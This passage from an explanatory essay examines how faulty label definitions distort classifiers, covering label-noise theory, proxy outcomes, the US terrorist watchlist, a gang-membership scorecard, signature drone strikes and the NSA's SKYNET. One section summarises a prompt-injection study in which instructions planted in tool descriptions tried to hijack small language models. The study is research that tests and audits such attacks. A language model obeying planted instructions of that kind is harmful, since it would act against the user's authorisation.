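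*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves a more general version of the formula, in which both rates can vary from person to person. It also shows that the ranking can stay the same despite some of this variation, for example when clerks make most of their mistakes on borderline cases, as tired people reading difficult files plausibly do.

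Tests on real data also suggest that some wrong labels matter little. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. Removing or correcting those labels did not change the models' ranking in the benchmarks.

### Why definition errors are different

The payroll rule wrongly labels 3,000 people "yes". Suppose instead that careless clerks had wrongly given that label to 3,000 people picked at random from the 999,000 non-fighters. P(L≠T) would be 0.3% in both cases. But the people the clerks mislabeled would have nothing in common, so the model would have no pattern to learn from them. With enough data, it would predict the labels best by identifying fighters, and the engineers might well end up with something like the second model in the table.

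Civil servants share traits such as office hours, calls to ministries and regular pay. The definition mislabels every civil servant and no farmers. A model that learns to recognise civil servants therefore predicts the label better, and training reinforces this. Definition errors generally work this way because a definition includes or excludes whole kinds of people.

For each kind of person, *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) compares the best guess from perfect knowledge of the labels with the best guess from perfect knowledge of the truth. If the two guesses agree, learning from faulty labels can still work, though it may take more data. The labels provide zero "relative signal strength", in the paper's terms, when the guesses disagree, as they do for the civil servants.

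Suppose people of this second kind make up a share ε of the population. Zhu and colleagues proved that, when there are two classes, no training method that uses only the faulty labels can guarantee an error rate less than ε/2 above the best possible one, however much data it has. With enough data, ordinary training that ignores the label faults is guaranteed to come within about ε of the best possible rate, so a more sophisticated method can improve little on it in the worst case. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) reaches a similar result and concludes that learning from faulty labels is impossible without either some correct labels or strong assumptions about the data.

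### How extra features can make a model worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) showed that adding a feature can make a model's predictions worse when the label is a stand-in for the true outcome. Developers commonly give a model every feature they have because they expect useful features to help and useless ones to have no effect.

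The main example is again arrest as a stand-in for crime. Take two people with the same number of past arrests, one from a heavily policed neighbourhood and one from a lightly policed one. If the neighbourhoods themselves have little effect on crime, the first person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence is more likely to lead to arrest where there are more police. He is therefore less likely to offend again, but more likely to be rearrested because his neighbourhood is still heavily policed. A model given his neighbourhood as an input will raise his score, which improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of crime.

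The general result concerns average squared error. Adding a feature raises or lowers people's scores. Among people who are alike on the other features, these changes add error in proportion to their variance and remove error to the extent that they follow the true outcome. If the changes go against the true outcome on average, adding the feature always makes predictions of that outcome worse. The measured score still improves, because more information generally improves predictions of the label.

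Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. They had real records of rearrest but had to simulate who committed new crimes, since nobody knows that. When the simulation made people arrested in heavily policed areas less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, a model that used only age and past arrests predicted new crimes better than one that also used whether the arrest took place in such an area. When the simulation made those people sufficiently more likely to reoffend, the larger model did better. The arrest records can't show which assumption is true.

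The evidence was better for a health-care programme, where the data were built to resemble real patient records. The label was a patient's future medical costs, and the true outcome was having at least three chronic illnesses in the following year. One model used 150 features, including past costs and demographic details. The other left those out and used 128 features about current health. The smaller model found more of the patients with high needs, however many places the programme had. It also selected more Black patients, who tend to incur lower costs than equally sick white patients because they have less access to care.

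However, extra features generally do help, as the conventional advice says, if the label differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise. The army's case is closer to the arrest example. A feature showing who has a government email address would help the model match the payroll by adding civil servants to the list.

### Attack labels that depended on the experiment

Careful software testing can miss a faulty definition, as a security experiment on AI systems shows. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) audited their earlier study of four small language models that could use tools such as a message outbox. The tool descriptions contained planted instructions in some requests and were clean in others. A grading program then checked whether each model had carried out an attack.

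The category was meant to cover unauthorised behaviour. But the program recorded an "attack success" whenever the request came from the group with planted instructions and the model used at least two tools, whether or not the user had authorised those actions. It counted the same actions as harmless when the descriptions were clean, so the results appeared to show that planted instructions caused attacks.

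Ahmed and Abbas rewrote the rules to consider only what the models had done and what the user had allowed. The original program had recorded 70 attack successes or hijack attempts among 180 distinct requests. Of these, 58 were authorised, benign actions. Only one remained a hijack attempt, one was a harmless failure to complete the task, and ten were too malformed to interpret. In a separate, more serious category, three of the four recorded leaks of protected data were genuine.

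The original software had passed its tests, which checked, for example, whether it applied its rules in the right order. One test case had the faulty rule built in, so the program had to make the mistake to pass. The study was also fully reproducible, which the researchers said "made the error exactly reproducible".

A simple test would have caught the problem. Ahmed and Abbas reran the original program on the same recorded model behaviour, changing only the note of which group each request belonged to. This changed 31 of the "attack success" labels. Such a test doesn't require knowing the true answer for any case, but it detects only labels that depend directly on something that should not affect them. For example, the army's payroll rule could pass a similar test for ethnicity and still be wrong about the teachers.

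The corrected rules are also a definition that people can dispute. Two reviewers, who didn't know which group each request came from, classified 96 requests and agreed with each other every time. They disagreed with the corrected rules on four requests, and one of those disagreements depended on whether an unauthorised goal counted as complete.

### A good detector with a bad score

Bad labels can also keep a test from showing that a model is good. In *Inference-Layer Security*, Lee (2026) simulated the usage logs of an imaginary AI company. Some of its customers tried to abuse the service, for instance by copying its model or flooding it with requests. Because Lee wrote the simulation, he knew which sessions were malicious. He then produced the labels that the company's safety team would realistically have, in which some verdicts arrived late, some attackers were missed, and some innocent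 customers were marked as malicious.

Lee trained a detector on these operational labels and scored it by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is roughly its average precision across all levels of recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. The detector scored 0.31 against the operational labels and 0.99 against the truth. It had learned to recognise attackers even though its training labels covered fewer than half of the malicious sessions, and the test against the operational labels counted many of its correct detections as false alarms.

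The result fits the formula for random mislabelling. Lee's simulation corrupted the labels of randomly chosen accounts, with odds that depended on the type of attack. Within each type, the attackers the labels missed looked much like those they caught, so the detector could learn from the labelled attackers and find the others. No definition in the simulation marked a whole class of innocent customers, such as academic researchers, as attackers. If Lee had included such a definition, the detector would probably have learned to flag those customers, and its operational score might well have gone up.

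Lee calls the 0.99 an optimistic ceiling because simulated data are cleaner than real data. A real safety team would have no such figure to compare with its 0.31, and might scrap the detector. Verdicts confirmed by human investigators would give the team a better estimate, but they arrive late and cover only some of the attackers. The detector scored 0.61 against labels of that kind.

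## Categories set by rule: watchlists and membership scorecards

Scores on a test set can't show that a definition is wrong, but people can examine the definition directly when it is public. Two sets of US rules for deciding who belongs to a dangerous group are now public: the rules for the terrorist watchlist, and a points form, introduced in March 2025, for deciding whether a Venezuelan citizen belongs to the gang Tren de Aragua. Neither needs machine learning. Officials read files and tick boxes, like the clerks in the fictional ministry, and produce yes-or-no records that engineers could train a model on.

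### How a name gets on the watchlist

The *2013 Watchlisting Guidance* (2013), a leaked manual that US agencies wrote for their own staff, explains the watchlist's rules in detail. Officials have revised the rules since then.

Using information they held, federal agencies "nominated" people to the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), which kept a classified database of people linked to international terrorism. NCTC analysts checked the nominations and passed qualifying names to the Terrorist Screening Center, which the FBI runs. The screening centre made the final decision and kept the watchlist. It then sent names to the systems that border officers, consulates, airport screeners and police use. The FBI sent purely domestic cases straight to the screening centre.

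Each nomination needed enough detail to identify the person and enough information to meet the standard of "reasonable suspicion". The nominating official had to point to specific information which, together with sensible inferences, suggested that the person had knowingly committed, prepared or aided terrorism, or done something "related to" it. The official needed more than a hunch but did not need concrete facts. A single uncorroborated source, even a social media post, could be enough if the agency found it credible.

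When reasonable people could disagree about a record, the official had to send it to NCTC. If the official had called someone a "known terrorist", NCTC presumed the label was correct unless it had specific and credible information to the contrary. Agencies had reviewed the rules after a man tried to bomb an airliner on 25 December 2009, and they clearly wanted most to avoid missing an attacker.

### Who counted as a terrorist

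The manual's definition of a "known terrorist" included anyone whom the United States or a foreign government had arrested for, or charged with, a terrorism offence, though in everyday English the term implies that guilt has been established. Officials could disregard an arrest if the information behind it looked faulty or politically motivated, but otherwise an arrest was enough to meet the definition.

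Officials could list anyone they reasonably suspected of being a known or suspected terrorist, and a "suspected terrorist" was someone reasonably suspected of involvement in terrorism. Read literally, this standard is circular, because an official needed only to suspect that somebody was suspected. This may be loose drafting, since another sentence required facts that reasonably supported the conclusion that the person had engaged in terrorism.

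Officials could establish suspicion in several ways, and some required much less than others.

| Basis for listing | What the official needed |
|---|---|
| The person's own conduct, such as forging documents | Usually specific information about what the person did |
| Association with a suspect | Specific information about the relationship |
| Membership of a designated terrorist organisation | Membership |
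| Membership of a group on a US list of intelligence priorities | Membership |
| Membership of another group that the agency itself had judged to be engaged in terrorism | Membership, and a written notice about the group |

The manual gives two examples to illustrate "specific information". A report that someone provides false travel documents for al-Qaida operatives would qualify, but a report that someone "is a supporter" would not, because it only attaches a label. For members of the groups in the table, however, the label was enough. Whoever decided which groups belonged on these lists therefore also decided whether thousands of people met the standard. For the last row of the table, an agency could choose the groups through its own internal process and notify the two centres by email.

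The rules allowed officials to list a "lone wolf" with no present link to any group, so they could have listed the solitary bomb-maker whom the ministry's two-indicator rule misses. Officials could also presume reasonable suspicion about anyone identified as the target of a raid against a designated organisation, so an earlier decision to pursue someone could serve as evidence against him.

### Who was left out, and who came back in

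The manual barred officials from listing people solely for their race, religion or national origin, or solely for speech that the US Constitution protects. Officials could not list people for purely ideological support of a designated organisation, because the support had to be "operational in nature". They also could not list the cleaners, repair workers and delivery drivers who served a group in the ordinary course of business. A person who "may be" a member did not qualify without further information.

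Some of the people whom these rules excluded came back through a list of exceptions. The exceptions applied to foreigners, including permanent residents of the United States, and the records went only to the departments that handle visas, immigration and borders. Officials could use them to add:

- the husband, wife or unmarried child under 21 of a foreign suspect, even with no suspicion about the relative
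- a foreigner who endorsed terrorist activity, although ideological support alone did not meet the main standard
- a person whom a credible source described as an "extremist", "militant" or "insurgent", if the context suggested a link to terrorism
- a person with a known relationship to a suspect but no known part in the suspect's activities

A suspect's daughter could therefore be on the watchlist at 20 and come off it on her 21st birthday, having done nothing in either year. One reason to keep such records is that US immigration law can bar the close relatives of people involved in terrorism. But an engineer who treated every name on the list as an example of a terrorist would be training a model to recognise suspects' children too. The model might then learn patterns in family travel, and this would raise its test scores.

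The manual also allowed officials to keep people on the watchlist, or add them, after a court had acquitted them of terrorism. This is partly justified, because a jury acquits when it has a reasonable doubt, and an official can share that doubt and still reasonably suspect the person. Officials had to weigh the facts and the circumstances of the acquittal in each case.

However, the rule makes it easier to enter the category than to leave it. An arrest was normally enough to list someone, and he could stay listed even after an acquittal. If an FBI investigation cleared him, he could be removed, but another agency's nomination could keep him on the list. NCTC had a code for people it had fully vetted and whom screeners should no longer check for, which is the closest the manual comes to recording that someone doesn't belong in the category.

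### What has changed since 2013

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recently published two accounts of the system. According to GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2026), an interagency committee last updated the guidance in 2023, and the Terrorist Screening Center became the Threat Screening Center in March 2025.

The standard is still generally reasonable suspicion, but the wording GAO gives differs from the 2013 version. It widens the standard by expressly including people who intend to engage in terrorism, whom the older manual mentioned only in its definition of a known terrorist. It also replaces "related to" terrorism with "in furtherance of" terrorism, which appears to narrow the standard. How much either change matters depends on how officials apply it.

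There are still exceptions to the reasonable-suspicion standard. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025) describes a subset of people who do not meet it but have some connection to a known or suspected terrorist. US citizens in this subset may lose benefits such as quicker airport screening. The No Fly List, by contrast, requires more than reasonable suspicion. A person must also pose a particular kind of threat, for example to an aircraft, or be capable of carrying out a violent attack that they threaten to commit.

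The screening centre does not publish the watchlist's size. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist* cites media reports of about 2 million people at the end of 2023, though a federal privacy board has put the number at about 1.1 million. NCTC's classified database, which supplies most of the names, held about 2.5 million identities in October 2020.

### Ten new organisations

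In 2025, the US government designated ten cartels and gangs as foreign terrorist organisations, following an executive order by President Trump. That August, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees NCTC, reported in *NCTC Supports Law Enforcement, Disrupts FTO-Designated Cartels and Gangs* (2025) that NCTC had added more than 21,000 cartel members and associates to its classified database within a month. NCTC had since created over 35,000 identities linked to the ten organisations and shared them with law enforcement. ODNI credited this work with keeping over 6,525 "terrorists" out of the country.

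The 2013 rules help explain why a designation has such a large effect. They defined terrorism as dangerous acts that appear intended to coerce a population or influence a government. Some cartels kill officials and terrorise towns for such purposes, but many of their workers only move drugs for money. A driver might carry cocaine for a cartel without ever having threatened anyone. Before the designation, an official would have had to link him to coercive violence to list him as a terrorist. Afterwards, his membership of the cartel would be enough under the 2013 rules.

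The change also affects people outside the cartel. The manual told officials to presume that anyone who smuggled goods, forged documents or ran safe houses for a terrorist group was knowingly supporting terrorism. Once the cartel counts as such a group, a forger who sells it passports can be classed as a terrorist facilitator, even though the forger's work hasn't changed.

The 2023 guidance may treat members and helpers differently, but NCTC evidently did not need new behaviour from people before adding them. Investigators are unlikely to have found 21,000 new suspects in a month, so many of the names probably came from files the government already had. GAO notes that the screening centre began developing a separate watchlist for transnational organised crime in 2015. Some of the 35,000 may have been on it, although ODNI does not say how many.

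### Why the count rises even if the threat doesn't

Suppose a country turns away 1,000 people a year at its border, 400 for links to groups that plan attacks and 600 for belonging to smuggling gangs. On 1 January, it designates the gangs as terrorist organisations.

| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Refused for links to attack planners | 400 | 400 |
| Refused for belonging to a smuggling gang | 600 | 600 |
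| Everyone refused | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reported as "terrorists refused entry" | 400 | 1,000 |

The number of terrorists refused entry has gone up by 150%, though border officers have turned away the same people. The increase comes entirely from the change in definition, so a minister would be wrong to present it as proof that the designation works, as would an opponent who presented it as proof that the country is under attack.

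The US figure of 6,525 could be partly of this kind. Immigration law already let officers refuse known drug traffickers, so they would presumably have turned away some of these people anyway. Others might have got in without the designation, for example if they had no criminal record and officers knew only that they belonged to a cartel. To separate the two groups, we would need to know how many of the 6,525 also met the old criteria, but ODNI's release gives only the total.

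A model trained on the list would change too, and its engineers might not notice because the code and the column heading would stay the same. If the new entries outnumbered the old ones in some region, people planning attacks would make up a smaller share of the examples, and the model could get better test scores by learning the habits of smugglers, who cross borders often and carry cash.

### The case for the wider list, and the case against

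The government argues that cartels and gangs kill Americans, mainly through fentanyl, and that the tools built to find terrorists can also find members of these groups. ODNI's release gives examples, including an alleged MS-13 gang member whom Border Patrol arrested in Los Angeles in August 2025 with the help of NCTC's intelligence. An officer who stops such a man has good reason to want to know who he is. Joe Kent, NCTC's director at the time, also credited the designation and the agencies' work with a record low in fentanyl deaths. The release offers no evidence for this, and deaths can fall for many other reasons, such as wider use of overdose treatments.

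Whether putting a cartel on the list is a definition error depends on the intended class. Cartel members belong in the class of "people who belong to organisations that do serious harm to Americans", but most of them don't belong in the class of "people who may carry out attacks for a political cause". The word "terrorist" has covered both classes, so people can easily switch from one to the other without saying so.

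The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Failure to Protect*, a critical account published in July 2026, was apparently written by the committee's Democratic minority staff. It repeatedly refers to what agencies told "minority staff" and credits a reporting law to Ranking Member Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat. Its conclusions are therefore one party's, though it cites its sources at length.

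The staff argue that the designations "redefined terrorism", a term that usually refers to political or social motives, by extending it to criminal organisations. They make a similar complaint about NSPM-7, a presidential memorandum on domestic groups. They also say the designations have stretched the people and resources available for counterterrorism. The claim about redefinition follows fairly directly from the definitions, but the evidence for stretched resources is thinner. The report documents large staff losses and the transfer of agents to immigration work, but for the cartel designations it mainly cites ODNI's own statement that NCTC had "surged" resources, and it doesn't identify any other investigation that NCTC dropped as a result.

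GAO's audit of January 2026 examined how state and local police use the watchlist, so it doesn't settle the dispute. When a police computer shows a possible match, the officer is supposed to call the screening centre, which can confirm the person's identity and update the record. In 12 of 26 interviews, officials said their officers did not always call. Reasons included heavy workloads and alerts that were hard to spot among other information on the screen. GAO concluded that the centre's records might be incomplete or out of date, and the FBI accepted all three of GAO's recommendations.

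These findings about record errors are useful, though the interviews covered only four states and can't represent the whole country. Better reporting would probably reduce these errors wherever officers fail to call the centre, but it wouldn't change who counts as a terrorist. If every officer called every time, the driver in the earlier example would have a more accurate address on record but would still be on the list.

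### A points system for gang membership

In March 2025, President Trump took a second, more severe measure against Tren de Aragua, one of the ten designated organisations, by invoking the Alien Enemies Act against the gang's members. This 1798 law allows a president to detain and remove citizens of a hostile country during a war or invasion.

The Department of Justice's *Guidance for Implementing the Alien Enemies Act* (2025) had ordinary officers decide who was a member of Tren de Aragua, using a form called the Alien Enemy Validation Guide. An "alien enemy" had to be at least 14 years old, a Venezuelan citizen, and neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States. The person also had to be a member of Tren de Aragua "as determined by reference to" the form, so the form served as the working definition of a member.

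The form has about twenty items, each worth between 2 and 10 points. These are some of them:

| Evidence | Heading on the form | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction for activity related to the gang | Judicial outcomes | 10 |
| Telling an officer that one is a member or associate, even unwittingly | Self-admission | 10 |
| Phone calls with known members about the gang's business | Documents and communications | 10 |
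| Taking part in crime with other members | Criminal conduct and information | 6 |
| Police or intelligence report naming the person as a member | Criminal conduct and information | 4 |
| Detailed news report on the person's activities as a member | Criminal conduct and information | 2 |
| Tattoo denoting membership or loyalty | Symbolism | 4 |
| Insignia, drawings or dress known to indicate allegiance | Symbolism | 4 |
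| Hand signs that the gang uses | Symbolism | 2 |
| Social media posts showing the gang's symbols or activity with known members | Symbolism | 2 |
| Group photo with two or more known members | Association | 2 |
| Living with known members | Association | 2 |

A person with eight or more points is validated as a member. With six or seven, the officer may validate the person after consulting a supervisor and the immigration agency's lawyers. With five or fewer, the officer should not validate the person "at this time". Points under at least one heading must come from conduct or information from the past five years. If all the points come from Symbolism and Association, the officer must consult the supervisor and lawyers even when the total is eight or more.

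| Evidence | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tattoo and intelligence report | 4 + 4 = 8 | Validated |
| Tattoo and insignia | 4 + 4 = 8 | Consultation needed, because both are Symbolism |
| Tattoo, insignia and news report | 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 | Validated |
| Tattoo and living with known members | 4 + 2 = 6 | Officer may validate after consultation |
| Tattoo alone | 4 | Not validated at this time |

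The consultation rule shows that somebody at the department saw the danger of relying on how people look and whom they associate with, but the rule is easy to get past. In the third row, a single news report worth two points removes the requirement to consult, even though the tattoo and the insignia still supply most of the score.

One of the items also broadens what "member" means. A person who tells an officer that he is an *associate* of the gang gets 10 points, enough to validate him as a *member*, even though the question distinguishes between the two. A shopkeeper who admits to doing favours for the gang could qualify this way.

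Several other items depend on "known members", which the form does not define. If officers count everyone they have validated as a known member, each validation makes the next one easier, because the person's flatmates and friends photographed with them can then score points.

### How one observation can count twice

Suppose an officer sees a tattoo on a man's neck, takes it for a gang symbol, and gives it four points. She, or a colleague in another agency, also writes a police report that identifies the man as a member because of the tattoo, which is worth another four points. The man now has eight points under two headings, so the officer can validate him without the special consultation, even though the tattoo is the only evidence.

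A single photograph can score 10 points. Suppose a young man posts a picture of himself with two known members, wearing clothes that officers associate with the gang and making one of its hand signs. The post scores 2, the clothes 4, the hand sign 2 and the group photo 2. All of these fall under Symbolism and Association, so the officer has to consult. If an analyst's report about the picture already names him as a member, the total is 14 and the officer no longer has to consult.

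The form does not prohibit this kind of double counting, but a careful supervisor could catch it, since a supervisor must approve every validation and may examine the supporting documents or require an interview. The form's rules are not evidence of how often officers have double counted.

A little probability shows why it matters. When two pieces of evidence are independent, each one multiplies the odds that someone is a member:

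odds after = odds before × r₁ × r₂

Here r is the chance of seeing the evidence if the person is a member, divided by the chance of seeing it if he is not. Adding points is a convenient way to do this multiplication, as adding logarithms is. But the formula requires that, among members and non-members separately, one piece of evidence doesn't make the other more likely.

The form includes no explanation of its weights, so suppose for illustration that each point doubles the odds. A four-point item then multiplies them by 16. If one person in 1,000 in some population is a member, the odds start at 1 to 999. A tattoo and a report score four points each, for a total of eight whether or not the report is independent. If it is independent, the two items raise the odds to 256 to 999, a probability of about 20%. If the report is based only on the tattoo, the correct odds are 16 to 999, or about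 1.6%.

The example also shows that eight points imply different chances of membership in different groups, even though the form uses the same threshold for all of them. Perhaps half the people whom police arrest at a gang's safe house are members, so eight points would make membership almost certain. Among all Venezuelan men in a large city, where members are much rarer, most people with eight points would not be members.

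### What a tattoo can tell an officer

A tattoo is useful evidence if many members have it and few other people do. If 30% of members and 1% of non-members have a certain design, seeing it multiplies the odds that someone is a member by 30. If 10% of non-members have it, seeing it multiplies those odds by only 3. The form gives no such figures and doesn't list any designs, so an officer who awards the four points has already decided that the tattoo denotes membership or loyalty, which is much of what the form is meant to establish.

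The gang may not have such a mark. Ronna Rísquez, a Venezuelan journalist who wrote a book about Tren de Aragua, has said that it does not identify its members by tattoos. If she is right, the numerator is small as well, and the tattoo may be almost useless as evidence of membership. Her view rests on reporting, and a count of tattoos among confirmed members and similar non-members would be stronger evidence.

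Robert Cerna, an official at Immigration and Customs Enforcement, defended the government's method in a sworn court statement in March 2025. He said staff had carefully vetted each person and had not relied on tattoos alone. This is consistent with the form, which gives a tattoo by itself only four points. But it doesn't address the worry that a tattoo and a report based on that tattoo could both add to a person's score.

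Cerna also acknowledged that many of the people removed had no criminal record in the United States. He argued that they had been in the country only a short time, and that the lack of specific information about them highlighted the risk they posed. The first point is reasonable, since new arrivals have had little time to get a record. The second makes the category very hard to test, because it treats the lack of a criminal record as a sign of danger when having one is also treated that way.

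### Why a low score is not a "no"

A footnote on the form states that a score of five or less "is not a finding that an alien is not an Alien Enemy". Officers may reopen the case whenever new information turns up.

This is correct as a statement about evidence. An officer who knows nothing about a woman will give her zero points, so a score of zero can't prove that she has no connection to the gang.

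But the form has only two possible results, "member" and "not validated at this time", and neither confirms that someone is not a member. An analyst would need a group of confirmed non-members to measure how often the form wrongly validates people who don't belong to the gang. Machine-learning researchers call such data "positive and unlabelled". Engineers can train a model on it, but only with extra assumptions, for example about how common members are among the unlabelled cases. If they record everyone below the threshold as non-members, they add a finding that the department says it did not make.

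The label of confirmed member is no more reliable, because a person receives it by scoring eight points on the form. A study that compared the form's results with the official list of validated members would therefore find perfect agreement. To check whether the form is accurate, an analyst would need evidence from outside it, such as a thorough investigation of a random sample of people with different scores.

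Courts could supply some. The March 2025 guidance told officers to notify each person that they would get no hearing, appeal or judicial review. On 7 April, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. J.G.G.* that people held under the Act must get notice and enough time to challenge their removal through habeas corpus, in which a judge reviews whether a detention is lawful. Other lawsuits have contested whether the Act can apply to a gang.

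Four days after the ruling, the Department of Justice issued a new version. It required officers to have the notice read aloud in a language the person understood and to allow a reasonable time for a habeas petition. The department did not change the scorecard's items or point values. A judge who hears such a petition can examine the evidence behind the score, ask whether the report and the tattoo are really the same piece of evidence, and find that the person is not a member, but the form still has nowhere to record that finding.

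## Categories set by resemblance: signature strikes and target scoring

Officials who used the watchlist rules or the gang scorecard knew whom they were assessing. In a *signature strike*, an armed force attacks unidentified people because their behaviour or appearance fits a pattern, called the signature, that it associates with militants. In a *personality strike*, the attacker knows who the target is and has decided in advance to kill that person.

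The best-known signature strikes are those by US drones in Pakistan and Yemen. In a lecture reported by the UCLA International Institute (2013), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller said that signature strikes made up the overwhelming majority of US drone attacks. Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012) cites a Reuters count of 500 "militants" killed by drones between 2008 and 2010. Only 8% were senior or mid-level figures, whose names the CIA might have known beforehand.

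In *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*, Zenko traces signature strikes to early 2008, when the Bush administration stopped requiring operators in Pakistan to confirm a suspected leader's identity before firing. The standard dropped again that summer, to what one official described as a "reasonable man" test: "If it seemed reasonable, you could hit it." President Obama reportedly objected when a CIA official first explained the practice to him, but he let it continue in Pakistan and in April 2012 allowed it in Yemen.

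The first US targeted killing away from a battlefield, in Yemen in November 2002, was only partly a signature strike, although Zenko counts it as one. The CIA had identified one of the six men it killed, the al-Qaeda planner Abu Ali al-Harithi, after an analyst recognised his voice on a phone call from the car. It judged the other five by whom they were with and by their sex. An official later said that the CIA would not have fired if the women in the group had been in the same car.

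### The signatures that officials described

The US government never published a list of signatures. ProPublica collected the examples that officials, mostly anonymous, gave to reporters between 2008 and early 2013. Some describe preparations for an attack, such as strangers assembling a car bomb in a compound, or a truck fitted out to attack the US embassy in Sanaa. Others describe the company people kept or how they moved, such as associating with known militants, going in or out of a known al-Qaeda compound, driving in a convoy like those of leaders on the run, or riding in a pickup truck with other armed men towards the Afghan border.

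Cameron Munter, a former US ambassador to Pakistan, gave the loosest definition, "a male between the ages of 20 and 40". Officials also joked that the CIA would see three men doing jumping jacks and think it had found a training camp.

A drone's camera can show that men are exercising, but not that they are training for terrorism. An official who lists "terrorist training camp" as a signature is therefore treating a conclusion as evidence. The gang scorecard's item for a tattoo "denoting membership" has a similar problem.

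The rules for Yemen were reportedly stricter. Officials said they looked for clear signs of an al-Qaeda leader or a plot against Americans, and were not targeting foot soldiers fighting the Yemeni government. Experts thought some strikes had nevertheless targeted local militants.

### Which signatures describe a lawful target

In *One Hell of a Killing Machine*, Heller (2013) assessed whether people who fitted each reported signature would be lawful targets. Under the laws of war, an attacker may target the fighters of an organised armed group, civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities, and military sites. If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, the attacker must assume that they are. For this purpose, the intended class is therefore "people and places that the law allows an army to attack", and each signature is a candidate for the working category.

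| Signature | Lawful target? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Planning attacks | Yes | Direct part in hostilities |
| Handling explosives or transporting weapons | Yes | Direct part in hostilities |
| Al-Qaeda compound or training camp | Yes | Military site |
| Armed men travelling towards the fighting | Depends | They may be going to fight, or may be armed for another reason |
| "Facilitators" | Depends | Some help with attacks, while others only recruit or raise money |
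| Man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity | No | Age, sex and place don't show what he does |
| Consorting with known militants | No | Relatives, traders and reporters do this too |
| Armed men in trucks in an area that al-Qaeda controls | No | Many men in rural Yemen carry guns |
| "Suspicious" camp in an area that al-Qaeda controls | No | Suspicion doesn't make a camp a military site |

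A "yes" in the table assumes that the people in question fit the signature. Heller adds that some signatures would be lawful only with evidence the United States was unlikely to have before firing.

An invented example shows how much the choice of signature matters. Suppose 1,000 groups of men drive through a valley in a year, and 50 of them are fighters on their way to battle. All the fighters carry rifles, but so do 380 of the other groups, because carrying rifles is common there. The signature "armed men in a truck" fits all 430 armed groups, so its precision is 50 out of 430, or 12%. Drones also see 20 of the fighter groups and one group of quarry workers loading explosives. The signature "loading explosives" has a precision of 20 out of 21, or 95%, but it misses 30 of the 50 fighter groups. A commander who mainly fears letting fighters through will be tempted to use the first signature,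 because it misses none.

Heller asked what each signature would establish about a person's conduct if the drone crew had observed it correctly. He did not set a minimum precision. His method therefore tests the definition, and it needs no labels or count of past hits. "Consorting with known militants" would fail this test even if the crew had never misread a video.

All this applies only in an armed conflict. Elsewhere, human rights law governs when the state may kill, and it generally allows officers to kill only when they have no other way to stop an imminent threat to life. A man asleep in a training camp is a legitimate target in a war, for example, but police who found him there would have to arrest him. Heller concluded that human rights law would prohibit most of the signature strikes that the laws of war permit.

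### The official defence

When Zenko wrote in 2012, no US official had defended signature strikes on the record. Officials instead spoke about strikes on particular people. Eric Holder, the attorney general, described strikes on "specific senior operational leaders", and Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, defended attacks on "known, individual members of the enemy". When a questioner raised signature strikes with John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, he replied that he had been talking about strikes on individuals. According to the journalist Daniel Klaidman, the CIA renamed signature strikes "terrorist attack disruption strikes".

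Officials told reporters off the record that each strike followed days of surveillance. One told the Los Angeles Times in 2010 that the targets were people "whose actions over time have made it obvious that they are a threat". Officials also argued that low-level people could be important to how a group functions, and said the criteria had tightened under Obama.

A better argument is that soldiers have never needed to know the names of the people they shoot at. A gunner identifies an enemy column by its uniforms and vehicles, which is also a judgement by resemblance, and the law allows it. If a group's fighters refuse to wear uniforms, an army that may lawfully attack them has to recognise them by something else.

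Heller accepts this argument for some of the signatures in the table. A uniform is good evidence because fighters wear it and hardly anyone else does. Assembling a car bomb is good evidence for the same reason, but being 25 and male is not, because that also describes many civilians. The argument therefore supports attacking unidentified people in principle, but the army still has to show that the particular signature separates fighters from the civilians around them.

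The government's low estimates of civilian deaths don't show this, because it reportedly counted men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later cleared them.

### SKYNET and the seven couriers

By 2012 the signature often came from long observation, and software helped assemble it. *Targeted killings and signature strikes* (Geographical Imaginations, 2012) describes operators watching a "pattern of life" through continuous video and algorithms that trace people's movements and networks. Once the pattern consists of data, a program can search for it across a whole country.

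The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried this in Pakistan with a programme called SKYNET. The Intercept published slides about it, leaked by Edward Snowden, in May 2015. The NSA wanted to find couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's leaders. It had *metadata* from about 55 million mobile phones, which showed who called whom, when and from where, but not what they said. Analysts turned each phone's records into about 80 features, such as trips between certain cities, changes of handset or SIM card, and how often the owner only received calls. They then trained a model to find phones whose use resembled that of known couriers.

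The analysts had seven known couriers. According to Christian Grothoff and J. M. Porup, who analysed the slides for Ars Technica in 2016, the analysts trained the model on six, mixed the seventh in with 100,000 randomly chosen phone users, and checked whether the model could find him. With the threshold set so that the model missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of the other people. A version with more training examples reduced this to 0.008%.

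Both rates were low, but they applied to 55 million phones. For illustration, suppose 1,000 of those phones belonged to couriers.

| Share of other people wrongly flagged | Couriers found | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 500 | about 99,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.008% | 500 | about 4,400 | 10% |

The share of couriers found is also very uncertain. If a model finds four out of seven, the usual 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 18% to 90%. This assumes the seven are a random sample of all couriers, which they can't have been, because they were the ones the NSA had managed to identify. More careful couriers, such as those who never carried a phone, would not be in the training data or the test. Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group whom Ars Technica consulted, also objected that the NSA had too few known cases to train and test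 a model.

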